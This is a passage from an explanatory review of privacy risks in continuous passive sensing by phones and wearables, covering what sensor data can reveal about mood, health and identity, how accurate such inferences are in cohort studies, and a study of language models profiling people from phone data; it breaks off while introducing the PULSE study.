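# Privacy risks of continuous passive sensing of emotion and behaviour, and the technologies proposed to reduce them

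## What passive sensing records and who can misuse it

In passive sensing, a device records a person's behaviour or body signals without the person having to do anything. A phone logs where its owner goes and when the screen lights up. A watch counts steps and heartbeats, and earbuds and headbands can record sound, head movement or brain activity. Companies shipped more than 543 million wearable devices in 2024, according to *Privacy in consumer wearable technologies* (Doherty, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025).

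Much of the research on these recordings concerns affect, which includes emotion, mood and stress. Psychologists often describe a momentary feeling by its valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how calm or excited the person feels). Software has to infer both from what sensors do measure, such as acceleration, light reflected from the skin or the time between two key presses.

In medicine, the practice is called digital phenotyping, which means estimating a person's health or mental state from data on their own devices. Martinez-Martin, Insel and colleagues note in *Data mining for health* (2018) that some researchers use the term only for signals from phones and wearables, while others include social media posts and internet searches. The term dates from 2015 and soon became the most common one in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. In *Digital phenotyping, behavioral sensing, or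 personal sensing* (2020), Mohr, Shilton and Hotopf grant that it suits doctors, because it associates sensing with genetics and diagnosis and lends the field legitimacy. But they object that it tells the people being observed almost nothing. A patient may gather that something scientific is going on, but not that researchers are conducting "a sensitive form of surveillance" of sleep, movements and contacts. Mohr and colleagues prefer "personal sensing", one of several plainer names that computer scientists already used. However, "sensing" describes only the recording, and much of the privacy risk lies in what software infers from the data.

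### From sensor to estimate

Mohr, Zhang and Schueller (2017), in *Personal Sensing*, laid out the route from signal to conclusion in four layers. Raw data come first. Software condenses them into features, which are quantities close to the measurement, such as the number of calls in a day. Features combine into behavioural markers, such as disturbed sleep or social withdrawal, and markers and features together point to a clinical state, such as depression. Kim, Kim and colleagues sorted 14 studies of suicide risk into the same layers in *Conceptualization From the Sensors to Suicide-Related Outcomes* (2026). The signals that matter most look roughly like this:

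| Signal | How the device gets it | Typical features | What researchers read into them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movement | Accelerometer | Steps, walking time, stillness at night | Activity, sleep |
| Location | GPS | Hours at home, distance, spread of time over places | Withdrawal, loss of interest |
| Pulse | Optical sensor that tracks blood volume under the skin | Heart rate, variation in the gap between beats | Stress |
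| Skin conductance | Electrodes that respond to sweat | Number of sudden rises | Arousal |
| Voice | Microphone | Pitch, speaking rate | Stress, emotion |
| Screen | Log of screen and app events | Screen time, hours of use, type of app | Sleep, habits |
| Typing | Log of key presses | Speed, time between keys | Possible signs of mood and concentration |

Some of what a watch displays is already an inference. *A Survey of Privacy Vulnerabilities of Mobile Device Sensors* (Delgado-Santos, Stragapede and colleagues, 2021) classes a watch's "stress" reading as a software sensor. The reading is a percentage that a program calculates from variation in the heartbeat.

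*EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) followed groups of students at one Korean university for about a month each in 2020, 2021 and 2022, 282 people in all. The students wore a Fitbit and used their own Android phones, with a logging app running in the background. In the 2022 group, each student's Fitbit stored heart rate every second and steps every minute. The phone measured ambient light five times a second and scanned for nearby Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices about once a minute. It also logged changes of location, calls, notifications, app switches and key presses (the type of key and the timing, not the text). The app uploaded all of this to a server every hour.

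At 15:10 the phone prompts the student to rate their stress from 0 to 6, one of ten prompts that day, and the student taps 4. This is the self-report label, a person's own rating of mood or symptoms, and it is the only item in the chain that refers directly to a feeling. Software then summarises the sensor streams over the previous 15 and 30 minutes, over three-hour blocks of the day so far, and over the six blocks of the day before. It also estimates last night's sleep from when the screen went on and off. For each stream and window, it computes statistics such as the average, spread, skew and irregularity. The 2022 data contain 10,581 such numbers for every prompt.

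Zhang and colleagues then split the ratings at the median into two classes, high and low. When they tested a model on a person's later days, they used that person's own median, so for a student whose median is 3, a 4 counts as high stress. A training algorithm searches thousands of such moments for combinations of columns that go with "high". Once trained, the model works without further ratings. It takes a new row of features and returns a probability, which an app can display as "stressed". That probability is only the chance that the student would have given a rating above their own median. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the two classes as clinical measures.

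Researchers estimate whether someone is "likely depressed" in the same way, but they replace the momentary rating with the score on a symptom questionnaire such as the PHQ-9. The PHQ-9 asks nine questions about the past two weeks, and a score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression. Labels are then scarce, because a questionnaire may supply only one score per person for the whole month, whereas the students in the 2022 group gave about 206 momentary ratings each.

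Martinez-Martin and colleagues call data such as the key timings Zhang and colleagues collected "content-free", and data such as locations, searches and posts "content-rich". Some systems collect much more content. The Stanford Screenomics app, which Kim, Robinson and colleagues (2026) describe in *Software Reference Architecture for Real-Time Mobile Digital Phenotyping*, runs silently and collects ambient sound, screenshots, GPS and motion. It reduces the sound to an average loudness per minute, but it reads the text in the screenshots and scores its sentiment from 1 to 10. Leaving out content protects people less than it seems to, because content-free data can still be used to infer personal matters, as Martinez-Martin and colleagues acknowledge.

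### What continuous recording adds

A doctor can learn little from a single pulse reading of 78, but the same reading at rest is notable if the person's watch has recorded around 60 for a year. Continuous recording supplies this personal baseline, and many behavioural signals are almost meaningless without one. Kim and colleagues give the example of falling social contact, which can signal a crisis in one person and be routine in another. They also give the best medical reason for sensing all day, which is that episodes of heightened suicidal thinking often last only one to three hours, so a questionnaire at a clinic visit will usually miss them.

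Anyone who holds the record can see when a person deviates from their baseline. A fortnight spent at home or a run of sleepless nights stands out without any machine learning. The baseline can also help identify the person. The review *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* points out that wearables use a person's unique baseline both to detect changes in health and to confirm who is wearing the device. In *Sharing digital health data responsibly*, Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar (2026) treat raw motion signals as a biometric identifier, like a fingerprint, and cite an experiment in which one day of accelerometer data was enough to re-identify people with 96% accuracy.

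### How researchers grade the estimates

The usual performance measure is AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. An AUROC of 0.6 for detecting stress means that the model scores a random stressed moment above a random unstressed one six times in ten.

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, can mislead when one class is rare. In a firm where 50 of 1,000 employees are depressed, a program that labels everyone healthy is 95% accurate but finds none of the depressed employees. Its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives every employee the same score. A much better program might catch 80% of the depressed employees and clear 80% of the others, yet its accuracy would be only 80%. It would flag 40 people correctly and 190 wrongly, so about five in six of those flagged would not be depressed. AUROC isn't inflated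 by the rarity of depression, but it doesn't show where to set the threshold for flagging someone or how many false alarms will follow.

Results also depend on whose data the researchers test on. If data from the same person is in both the training set and the test set, a model can score well by recognising the person from their walk or phone habits and predicting the stress they generally report. Testing on people absent from training prevents this. Zhang and colleagues ran three tests and reported average AUROCs of 0.598 on a person's own later days, 0.568 on unseen people from the same year and 0.542 on another year's group. These figures take the best of many models for each label, so if anything they overstate the method's performance. The first two are also not strictly comparable, because the cutoff between high and low for unseen people came from the training group's median. The relevant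 test depends on the use: a watch that has had months to adapt to its owner resembles the first, and an employer screening new staff resembles the others.

### Four harms

The simplest harm is exposure of raw data, where someone sees recordings they should not have seen and does not need to infer anything from them. A location trace shows where a person sleeps and which clinic they visit. Doherty and colleagues mention a security incident that exposed more than 61 million fitness tracker records.

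Re-identification means matching a record stripped of names to the person it came from. Companies often reassure users that their data are "de-identified", but *What Clinicians Should Tell Patients About Wearable Devices and Data Privacy* warns that this may give them a false sense of security. Mohr and colleagues cite a study of 1.5 million Europeans in which four location points were enough to single out 95% of them. Discarding the coordinates and keeping only features computed from them does not remove the risk. *From Coordinates to Context* (2025), a study of stress recognition from phone data, simulates an attacker who has obtained the feature database and some earlier data on the users. It treats features that measure how regularly a person returns to the same places as a particular risk, and its privacy-aware version removes them.

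Attribute inference means deriving a trait that a person did not disclose, such as their sex or a diagnosis. Permission screens offer limited protection against it. The camera, microphone and GPS require explicit consent, but Delgado-Santos and colleagues point out that the accelerometer, touchscreen and network logs have weaker protection, even though they can also reveal demographic and health information. Someone who lets an app count their steps has not obviously agreed to let it estimate their mood. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) therefore recommends asking separately for consent to raw data and consent to sensitive inferences.

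Attackers can also use a trained model for attribute inference. They first find out whether a person's data was used to train the model, which is called membership inference. If everyone in the training set had depression, knowing that a person was in it reveals their diagnosis. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that membership inference is a real threat only under strict and often improbable conditions.

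The fourth harm comes from acting on an inference. *AI-Driven Urge Regulation Assistant (AURA)* (2026) presents a wearable system that predicts cigarette cravings to help people quit, and also describes how it could be misused. An advertiser could time its adverts to the predicted craving. Employers, insurers or governments could make jobs, coverage or services depend on monitored behaviour, and smokers on low incomes would have the least power to refuse. A wrong estimate can do as much damage as a correct one. Martinez-Martin and colleagues observe that the models produce probabilities while institutions need yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to discharge a patient. The 190 healthy employees on the firm's list would be harmed when their probabilities were turned into decisions.

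### Who could misuse the data

Activity-tracker data usually travel over Bluetooth from the watch to a phone app, then to the manufacturer's servers, and then to any outside apps the user has authorised, according to *Wearable Activity Trackers*, a survey of 236 studies (Salehzadeh Niksirat, Velykoivanenko and colleagues, 2024). Possible adversaries are found at different points along this path.

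- The service itself holds the data by design and has no need to attack anything. It can draw new inferences from old recordings or sell them on.
- An insider, such as an engineer or a research assistant, may have the same access without the company's approval.
- A data buyer typically receives records without names, so re-identification and attribute inference are the main worries. Mohr and colleagues cite a test of leading mental health and smoking-cessation apps in which more than 80% shared data for advertising or marketing.
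- A thief gets whatever the servers or the phone happen to store.
- An employer, or an insurer, school or court in a similar position, may receive an estimate with a name already attached and has the power to act on it.
- Another participant in a study or a shared training scheme sees the common model, and perhaps other people's contributions to it.

Not all of them are strangers. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues include research on abusive partners who use trackers to stalk and threaten.

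These risks depend a good deal on where the data are analysed. Most phone-sensing platforms upload raw data and analyse them later, which gives the service, its insiders and any thief a full copy. Kim and colleagues built one version of their app that analysed the data on the phone and another that relied on the cloud. In simulated use, the phone version updated its estimates in 0.9 to 9.3 seconds, while the cloud version took between 30 seconds and more than six minutes. Apps therefore do not need to upload everything, at least for estimates as simple as these.

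Technical remedies help least against an employer who lawfully receives a named person's score and acts on it. Three technologies address earlier stages. Federated learning trains a shared model from updates that phones or hospitals send instead of raw data. It aims to keep the raw data from the service, its insiders and anyone who breaks into its servers. Differential privacy adds noise to a statistic or a model so that one record or one person can change it only slightly. This limits re-identification and membership inference by data buyers, other participants and anyone else who sees the output. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result without showing each other their inputs, which protects those inputs from the server and other participants while the computation runs. *Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction* (2025) lists it among the cryptographic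 protections for emotional signals.

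## What cohort studies show about inferring mood, illness and personality

How much an insurer or a data buyer can learn from a sensor record depends on how accurate a model's estimates are for people who were not in its training data. Most of the evidence comes from cohort studies, in which researchers follow volunteers for weeks or years, gather their sensor data on a central server, and compare a model's estimates with what the volunteers or their doctors report. Accuracy varies widely by trait. Current models can identify the sex of a watch's owner almost every time, but they do little better than chance at estimating whether someone new is stressed at a given moment.

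### The early studies, and what happened with new people

The best-known early study is StudentLife, which ran for ten weeks at Dartmouth College in the spring of 2013. An Android app on the phones of 48 undergraduates recorded movement, location, screen use and nearby conversation, and estimated sleep. The students also rated how they felt several times a day. Researchers still train models on these data. *Metaheuristic-optimized cross-modal attention networks for multimodal mental health assessment in college students* (Liu and Qian, 2026) reports that about a quarter of the location readings and almost a third of the students' ratings are missing.

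In *Mobile Phone Sensor Correlates of Depressive Symptom Severity in Daily-Life Behavior* (2015), Saeb and colleagues analysed two weeks of usable GPS data from 28 adults. Those with more depressive symptoms tended to move around less and keep less regular daily rhythms.

In *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones* (2020), Stachl and colleagues logged 624 volunteers' phone use for 30 days and tried to predict their scores on the Big Five personality traits. The median correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.37, which means the predictions accounted for about 14% (0.37 squared) of the variation between people. An advertiser could use such a model to sort a million phone owners roughly into more and less outgoing groups, but it would be unreliable for judging any one person.

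These studies mostly tested their models on the same kind of people they had trained them on. Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, analysed more than 57 million GPS points to test whether predictions hold up in more varied groups. Their procedure reached an AUROC of 0.82 in a uniform group of 57 students but did not generalise well to a large, demographically mixed sample. Adler, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning for passive mental health symptom prediction*, noted that earlier teams had usually trained models on one short study of similar people using the same app. They combined data from StudentLife and CrossCheck, a study of people with schizophrenia, to test whether models could work across both.

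In GLOBEM, the broadest test of this kind, Xu and colleagues reran published depression models on several datasets. Many of the models performed close to chance on people from a new dataset. *Domain adaptive uplift modeling across heterogeneous mental health cohorts* (2026) cites GLOBEM as evidence that depression models often perform markedly worse on populations other than the one they were trained on.

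### Age, sex, sleep and pregnancy

Since then, companies that make watches have trained models on data from far more people. A foundation model first learns from a huge collection of unlabelled recordings to condense a day or a week of signals into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the recording. Researchers then fit a simple formula that predicts each trait from the embedding. Fitting the formula takes labels from relatively few people, so the owner of a foundation model can easily add another prediction.

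Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensor Data*, trained a model at Apple on data from 161,855 participants in a heart and movement study. Its inputs were 27 hourly quantities that the watch and phone calculate, such as steps, walking speed and resting heart rate. They combined it with an older model of the raw optical pulse signal and tested the pair on people left out of training. For comparison, they built a simple baseline from each quantity's average and spread. The baseline also included the person's age, sex and body mass index, except when predicting age or sex.

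| What the model predicts | Simple baseline | Combined foundation models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | Off by 7.9 years on average | Off by 2.5 years on average |
| Sex | AUROC 0.931 | 0.999 |
| Pregnancy in a given week | 0.804 | 0.921 |
| Current smoking | 0.777 | 0.881 |
| Anxiety in the person's medical history | 0.754 | 0.822 |
| Recent respiratory infection | 0.632 | 0.763 |
| Recent injury | 0.608 | 0.688 |
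| Asthma | 0.621 | 0.649 |

The result for sex looks suspiciously accurate, and Erturk and colleagues acknowledge possible data leakage. Some of the 27 quantities come from formulas that already include the owner's age and sex, so the model may partly be recovering information the owner entered. However, the pulse model, which uses only the raw signal, scored 0.997 for sex and was off by only 2.9 years for age, so leakage probably isn't the main explanation. Age and sex are among the most reliable inferences from watch data.

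Sleep duration can also be inferred from other data. The Apple model had no sleep data among its inputs, but together with the pulse model it accounted for 60% of the variation in people's average weekly sleep duration. This was possible because people stop walking and their hearts slow when they sleep. The reference was the watch's own sleep estimate rather than a laboratory measurement, so the figure shows how well one part of the watch's record can be used to reconstruct another. Switching off sleep tracking may therefore not keep a person's sleep private.

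Anyone with a few weeks of a phone's location data can infer its owner's home, workplace and daily routine with even less modelling. The place where the phone spends most nights is usually the owner's home, and the place where it spends weekday mornings is often their workplace or school.

The pregnancy results show that a model with a strong average can perform much worse for some groups. The combined model scored 0.926 for white women but only 0.713 for Black women, for whom the simple baseline did better, at 0.823. The dataset contains few pregnant weeks from Black participants, so the gap is uncertain. Still, the model may well make the most mistakes about people missing from the training data.

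### How much of the illness signal is age

Even a plain step count contains medical information. Wu, Zhu and Xu (2026), in *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction*, trained a foundation model called StepFM on step counts alone and tested it on 21 conditions. It scored 0.851 for diabetes, 0.832 for heart failure and 0.828 for stroke. It scored 0.664 for depression, one of its weaker results, and averaged 0.732 across all conditions. A much simpler statistical model with hand-made features, such as daily totals and time spent sitting, averaged 0.707, so an attacker could do almost as well without a foundation model.

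Wu and colleagues could pick out people with diabetes from their step counts, which is evidence against their claim that step counts inherently preserve privacy. They base that claim on step counts containing much less detail than raw motion signals. Removing detail makes it harder to see what someone was doing at a particular time, but it did not keep their health private.

Such a model could, however, score well on diabetes, heart failure and stroke by estimating age, because older people walk less and have more of all three. The StepFM comparison does not rule this out, since it included no model that used age and sex alone.

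In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues at Google trained a model called SensorFM on Fitbit and Pixel Watch data from five million people. They then tested it on a separate group of 13,985 people, using 35 targets that covered heart health, metabolism, sleep, mental health, lifestyle and demographics. SensorFM beat models built on hand-made sensor features on 34 of the 35 targets. It also beat models given only demographic facts, such as age, on 24 of the 30 targets where that comparison was made. On the other six, the sensor data gave no advantage over demographic facts. This is unsurprising for some of the six, such as standard heart-risk scores, which doctors calculate partly from age.

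The big models did less well in the largest public test. In *OpenMHC*, Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026) released data from 11,894 users of a Stanford heart-study app and rebuilt Apple's model and an earlier Google one, since neither company had published its own. They compared these with a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, in this case age, sex, body mass index and a few summary statistics from the sensors. Across 12 medical conditions and risks, no other model beat the linear model overall.

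This suggests that much of a model's apparent ability to infer illness comes from detecting demographic traits such as age. It does not refute the companies' results, because only the linear model included the demographic facts, half the participants contributed less than about eight days of data, and the rebuilt models may be worse than the originals. How a model infers illness also matters less for privacy than for medicine. An insurer that obtains an anonymous step record benefits from an estimate of the owner's diabetes risk, even if the estimate works only because the steps reveal the owner's age.

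### Depression over weeks, months and years

Depression is the most studied target in this field, and the four recent studies below address different questions about it. *Longitudinal wearable monitoring and polygenic risk for incident major depressive disorder* (Zhang, Folarin and colleagues, 2026) concerns future diagnoses. It used data from All of Us, an American research programme that links Fitbit data to genomes and medical records, to follow 3,030 adults of European ancestry who had no recorded depression at the start. Participants wore a Fitbit for a median of five years, and 284 received a first diagnosis of depression.

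The study measured performance with the concordance index, which is the probability that, of two people, the model gave the higher risk to the one diagnosed sooner. It uses the same scale as AUROC. A model using ordinary background facts scored 0.637, and adding a genetic risk score raised this to 0.650. Adding each person's activity and sleep from the first six months raised it to about 0.679, and monthly updates raised it to 0.703.

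The wearable data therefore added more than the genetic score did. In the model, a month with about 10,900 steps a day was associated with a 41% lower rate of new diagnoses than a month with about 5,950. Irregular sleep duration was associated with a higher rate. Most of these associations remained when the researchers discarded data from the six months before each diagnosis, so they don't merely reflect people who were already ill but not yet diagnosed. A score of 0.703 is modest for a model that uses years of monitoring and a genetic test. The model can rank a population by risk, but it will often place a lower-risk person above a higher-risk one.

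Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety*, asked whether phone data can show that someone is getting better or worse. They recorded two weeks of movement, ambient light, screen time and app use from 95 South Korean adults, 94 of whom had no psychiatric diagnosis. Clinicians rated everyone's symptoms before and after. The researchers then used a model to classify whether each person's score had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

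The model reached an AUROC of 0.74 for depression and 0.69 for anxiety when its inputs included the first clinical rating. In a stricter test, in which no data from the test group was used to build any part of the system, both scores were 0.72. When the researchers removed the first rating, leaving only phone data, age and sex, the scores fell to 0.57 and 0.59. For depression, accuracy was 47%, the same as always predicting "no change", because 47% of the participants had not changed.

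The first rating helps so much partly because most of these people had very few symptoms, and someone who starts at zero cannot go down. A study that reported only the score of 0.74 would have made this benefit appear to come from the phone.

In *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* (2026), Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues tested passive sensing under more favourable conditions by building a separate model for each person. They recruited 15 patients with recurrent depression in Frankfurt. For up to a year, the patients wore a Samsung watch, ran a sensing app on their phones and rated two core symptoms from 0 to 10 every evening. They also recorded short answers to spoken prompts, which software analysed for tone of voice, not content. Four patients gave fewer than 90 usable ratings and were excluded from the analysis, leaving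 11.

The test imitated real use by training each model on at least 60 days of a patient's data and then having it predict up to 30 later days. The predictions were compared with a simple baseline, which predicted the patient's average from the training period every day. A linear model beat this baseline for eight of the 11 patients. A more flexible model, which can capture thresholds and combinations, also beat it for eight, though not the same eight, and neither model beat it for two patients.

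The gains were mostly small. In the patients for whom the linear model worked, it reduced the average error by 0.05 to 1.23 points on a scale from 0 to 20. Before the study, the researchers had registered a stricter standard that required the model to explain at least 30% of the day-to-day variation and be off by less than one point on average. No patient's model met that standard, and the researchers replaced it with the comparison against the average.

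That comparison is also fairly easy to win. When a patient slowly improves over a year, their old average soon becomes a bad prediction. The models' inputs included the date as well as the sensor readings, so some of their advantage may come from following a slow trend. I think the result is good evidence that some patients' sensor readings contain information about their mood, but weak evidence that anyone could use them to track a particular patient from day to day.

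A larger study, *An Explainable Anomaly Detection Framework for Monitoring Depression and Anxiety* (Zhang, Folarin and colleagues, 2025), looked for unusual weeks rather than predicting a score. It used data from 2,023 Fitbit users who had gone at least eight weeks with almost no symptoms. The researchers scaled each person's sleep, steps and resting heart rate to that person's own norm and trained a model to reproduce normal weeks. The model raised an alarm when it reproduced a new week poorly. The researchers then checked the alarms against 393 episodes in which someone's depression or anxiety score had risen by at least five points.

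The model found 88% of the episodes, and the scoring rule counted 73% of its alarms as correct. But the rule was generous, because each episode covered 35 days and a single flagged week anywhere in that period counted as a success. About 5% of normal weeks exceed the alarm threshold. An alarm that went off at random in 5% of weeks would flag at least one of five separate weeks 23% of the time, and the model had more chances than that because it checked a new, overlapping week every day. The 88% is therefore far from the accuracy a user would experience with a watch that reported on their mental health each morning.

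### Momentary emotion

Emotion is even harder to infer from one hour to the next. In the EmoPhone study, models did only slightly better than guessing on students whose data were not used in training. More data and larger models have not obviously solved the problem. In the OpenMHC test, the best models reduced the error on five measures of mental well-being by only 1.6% compared with the linear model, with a margin of error from about 4% worse to 7% better. Those measures were survey answers, which should be easier to predict than a passing feeling because they change more slowly.

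These studies therefore give little support to products that claim to read new users' emotions from a watch or phone alone. This finding applies to the behavioural and bodily signals in the studies. A person's typed or spoken words may reveal much more, and language models, which can also interpret sensor readings, have changed what software can do with those words.

### Where accuracies above 90% come from

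Other studies report much higher figures. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression* (Amin, Schreynemackers and colleagues, 2025) found only nine studies that had followed patients with diagnosed depression for at least 12 weeks, four of which reported accuracies between 81% and 91%. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (Morgado, 2026) mentions studies of anxiety with accuracies above 90%. It also reports that the median passive-sensing study had about 60 participants and that only 2% of studies tested their model on an outside group.

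Small samples produce high scores partly by luck. Liu and Qian's model of depression reached 87.4% accuracy on StudentLife, but the test group contained seven students, and the margin of error ran from 62% to 98%. Liu and Qian call this figure overoptimistic. When they applied the same model to the College Experience Study, which followed more than 200 students over five years, accuracy dropped to 72.3%. Further training on the new data raised it to 83.9%. When many teams try many models on groups as small as seven, some will get 90% by chance, and people remember those results.

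The second cause is that the same people appear in training and testing. Suppose a study follows 20 people for 30 days and labels ten of them depressed for the whole month. The researchers shuffle the 600 days of data and keep a fifth of them for the test. Every person then has days in both the training and test sets, so a model that only recognises people can give the right label almost every time, though it would have to guess for someone outside the study. The better the signals identify people, the larger this error becomes, and they identify people very well. Apple's model even learned its embeddings by matching different weeks from the same person.

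Some models also receive inputs that already contain much of the information they are meant to predict. The model in the South Korean study used the clinical rating, and Liu and Qian's model used students' own ratings of their mood and energy from the previous week, with mood among its most useful features. Using self-ratings is sensible for a counselling app whose users answer questions willingly, but the model's performance is weak evidence of what an employer could infer from sensors alone.

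Better study design would remove these problems, but people would still differ in what is normal for them. Morgado points out that the same pattern of movement can mean different things depending on a person's job, income and culture. Someone might stay home for a week because of depression, a broken ankle, a new baby or a deadline.

In the Frankfurt study, the most informative signals differed from patient to patient. App use mattered most for one, while variation in the heartbeat mattered more for two others. These relationships can also change as a person's treatment or routine changes, or with the seasons, so a model that worked for someone in spring may fail for the same person in autumn.

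### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 10 out of 100 people are depressed, and that a model has a sensitivity of 70% (the share of depressed people it flags) and a specificity of 70% (the share of the others it clears). The model flags 7 of the 10 depressed people, misses 3, and wrongly flags 27 of the other 90. Of the 34 people flagged, 7 are depressed, so a flagged person has about a 21% chance of being depressed.

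The model is still informative, since a flag doubles the probability that a person is depressed, from 10% to 20%. But most flagged people are healthy, because healthy people outnumber depressed people nine to one and the model wrongly flags a moderate share of them. The table shows the same calculation for models of different quality, using 1,000 people of whom 100 are depressed. The calculation assumes that the scores of depressed and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width, and that the threshold makes sensitivity and specificity equal.

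| AUROC | Sensitivity and specificity | People flagged | Of these, depressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.57 | 55% | 460 | 55 (12%) |
| 0.66 | 62% | 404 | 62 (15%) |
| 0.77 | 70% | 340 | 70 (21%) |
| 0.90 | 82% | 244 | 82 (34%) |

StepFM's score for depression corresponds to the second row. Even in the last row, which is better than any result for depression in the large studies above, two out of three flags are wrong. A stricter threshold would flag fewer people and make each flag more reliable, but the model would miss more people who are depressed.

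### Why weak estimates are still a privacy problem

A model that is usually wrong can still harm people. In the first example, 21% of the 34 people on the list are depressed, compared with under 5% of the other 66. An insurer could profit from that difference by charging everyone on the list more, without knowing which of them are depressed. An advertiser could profit from an even smaller difference. Both care about averages, so a model can be accurate enough for them long before it is accurate enough for a doctor.

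The 27 healthy people on the list have no illness to reveal, but the model has still attached a sensitive label to them, and they may never find out. Such errors are more likely for people who work nights, use a wheelchair, care for a baby or come from a group with little training data, because a model trained on other people is more likely to classify their behaviour as abnormal. To correct the record, they may have to disclose their real circumstances, and so lose some privacy because the inference was wrong.

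Accuracy also depends on who holds the data. Amin and colleagues found higher accuracy in studies that fitted models to individuals or combined several kinds of data. A buyer with one week of a stranger's step counts can do neither. The company that runs the watch and its app may have years of data on the same customer, and if the app also collects mood ratings, the company can use them as labels to train its models. The Frankfurt models needed at least 60 days of a patient's past data, including a mood rating every evening, before they could make predictions. The most accurate inferences are therefore likely to come from a service that the person chose and helped to train. This is one reason for interest in training mood models through federated learning.

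Taking the watch off does not fully prevent these inferences. Schreynemackers and colleagues gave their models a record of when data were missing, because patients sometimes stop using their devices when they feel worse. These gaps contributed noticeably to the predictions for four of the 11 patients.

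## What language models infer from the data on a phone

The models in the cohort studies needed labels for each trait, but a large language model does not. It has learned how people write about medication, pregnancy, debt and religion from a vast general collection of text. A company can therefore give it someone's calendar and ask in plain English what the entries suggest about their health, or ask about their politics just by rewording the request.

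*From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how methods changed across more than 300 works on psychology and computing. Researchers used to design features for each task. From 2018 they could adapt one pre-trained model to many tasks with fewer labelled examples, and since 2023 large language models have handled some of these tasks with very little extra training. *Position* (2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models, argues that this makes profiling possible for many more malicious users. It also finds that only 5.8% of published work deals with such indirect inference.

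Federated learning offers little protection here, because a general language model is already trained and the person's data is merely its input.

### Contacts, a calendar and ten photos

Radway, Robert and colleagues built PRIVA-SEE, a system that imitates what an advertising company could do with ordinary app permissions. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, they recruited 465 American adults, who installed the app on their own phones. It asked for access to their contacts, calendar, photos, current location and, on iPhones, reminders.

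The app uploaded at most 5,000 contacts, 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, and ten photos. It picked photos likely to be revealing, favouring screenshots and images in folders with names such as "private" or "secret". A server then reduced each contact to a name, area code and organisation, and converted the GPS coordinates to an address. Two of Meta's open Llama models analysed the results, one for text and one for images. Both were instructed to draw sensitive conclusions about matters such as politics, relationships and diagnoses. A final step selected the five statements about each person that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate.

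Profiling one person took an average of 2.73 minutes on a cluster of eight GPUs, the chips that run language models. That is at most about 22 minutes of total GPU time, and no one had to train a model for any of the traits.

Participants rated 48.8% of the statements as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate, and 30.9% as somewhat or extremely inaccurate. About a quarter of the statements concerned location, 17.4% finances, 8.5% medical conditions and 2.6% mental health. Some were specific enough to identify people, with 1.9% containing an exact address and 2.3% naming the user, a friend or a relative.

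Many of the correct statements required little more than reading. One participant's calendar contained the entry "Happy 2 Months on Concerta", and the model inferred that they had ADHD and took medication for it. A colleague who saw the entry could have inferred the same, but no company could have paid people to read the calendars of millions of customers.

The system also exposed people who had never installed the app. Of the statements, 23.9% were about the user "or someone close to them", and 9.6% were about family or relationships. The model inferred that one participant, or someone close to them, had a child with a genetic condition because the participant's contacts included a children's genetics clinic. An ultrasound appointment in another participant's calendar revealed a sister-in-law's pregnancy.

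### How far to trust the 48.8%

Participants themselves judged whether the statements were accurate. This was probably the only practical way to check facts such as a relative's illness, but it favours vague statements. One statement described a participant as a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income, which is true of millions of Americans. Statements about "you or someone close to you" are also easier to get right than statements about one person. Radway and colleagues did not show participants any statements written about somebody else, so we can't tell how many of the statements rated accurate would have fitted a stranger equally well.

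The PRIVA-SEE paper compares its result with an earlier finding that data brokers were right only 24.4% of the time about a person's gender and age group. The comparison favours PRIVA-SEE because the brokers had to answer the same question about everyone, whereas PRIVA-SEE could choose the five statements for which it had the best evidence. PRIVA-SEE's percentage also doesn't show how many of a person's secrets the system missed.

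A third of the inaccuracies that participants explained involved wrong assumptions about income, which the model sometimes guessed from the neighbourhood. Low earners were heavily overrepresented in the study, so this error might be less common in the wider population. In other cases the information was correct but was about someone else. The model took one participant for a horse owner or rider because of a photo of their daughter.

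Radway and colleagues regard their accuracy figures as a lower bound, because a large company would have more photos, better models and more computing time. This is plausible, especially as the Llama models date from 2024, but the experiment didn't test it. The study also used only a snapshot of each phone, with one current location and no continuous movement or heart-rate data, so it is better evidence of the risk from what people store on their phones than of the risk from continuous sensing. An app that stayed installed could repeat the analysis every week and detect each new appointment.

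People were less willing to share data after seeing the statements. Before and after using the app, participants rated how comfortable they would be giving a social media company each of four types of data (contacts, calendar, photos and location). Comfort fell for all four, most for photos and least for contacts, which few people had wanted to share to begin with. Afterwards, 52% said they would handle permissions differently and 28% said they would not. However, the study had no control group, participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and nobody later checked the participants' phone settings.

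People were comfortable with 66% of the accurate statements but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones, so accuracy alone did not seem to upset them. Those who disliked an accurate statement usually said its subject was private.

### An agent that investigates sensor data

*PULSE* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could find moments when a person might welcome emotional support. It used data closer to continuous sensing, collected over five weeks from the phones of 50 cancer survivors. The phones recorded movement, location, screen use and estimated sleep, and some also recorded app use or typing activity. The participants also answered short surveys three times a day and wrote brief diary entries about what was affecting their emotions.

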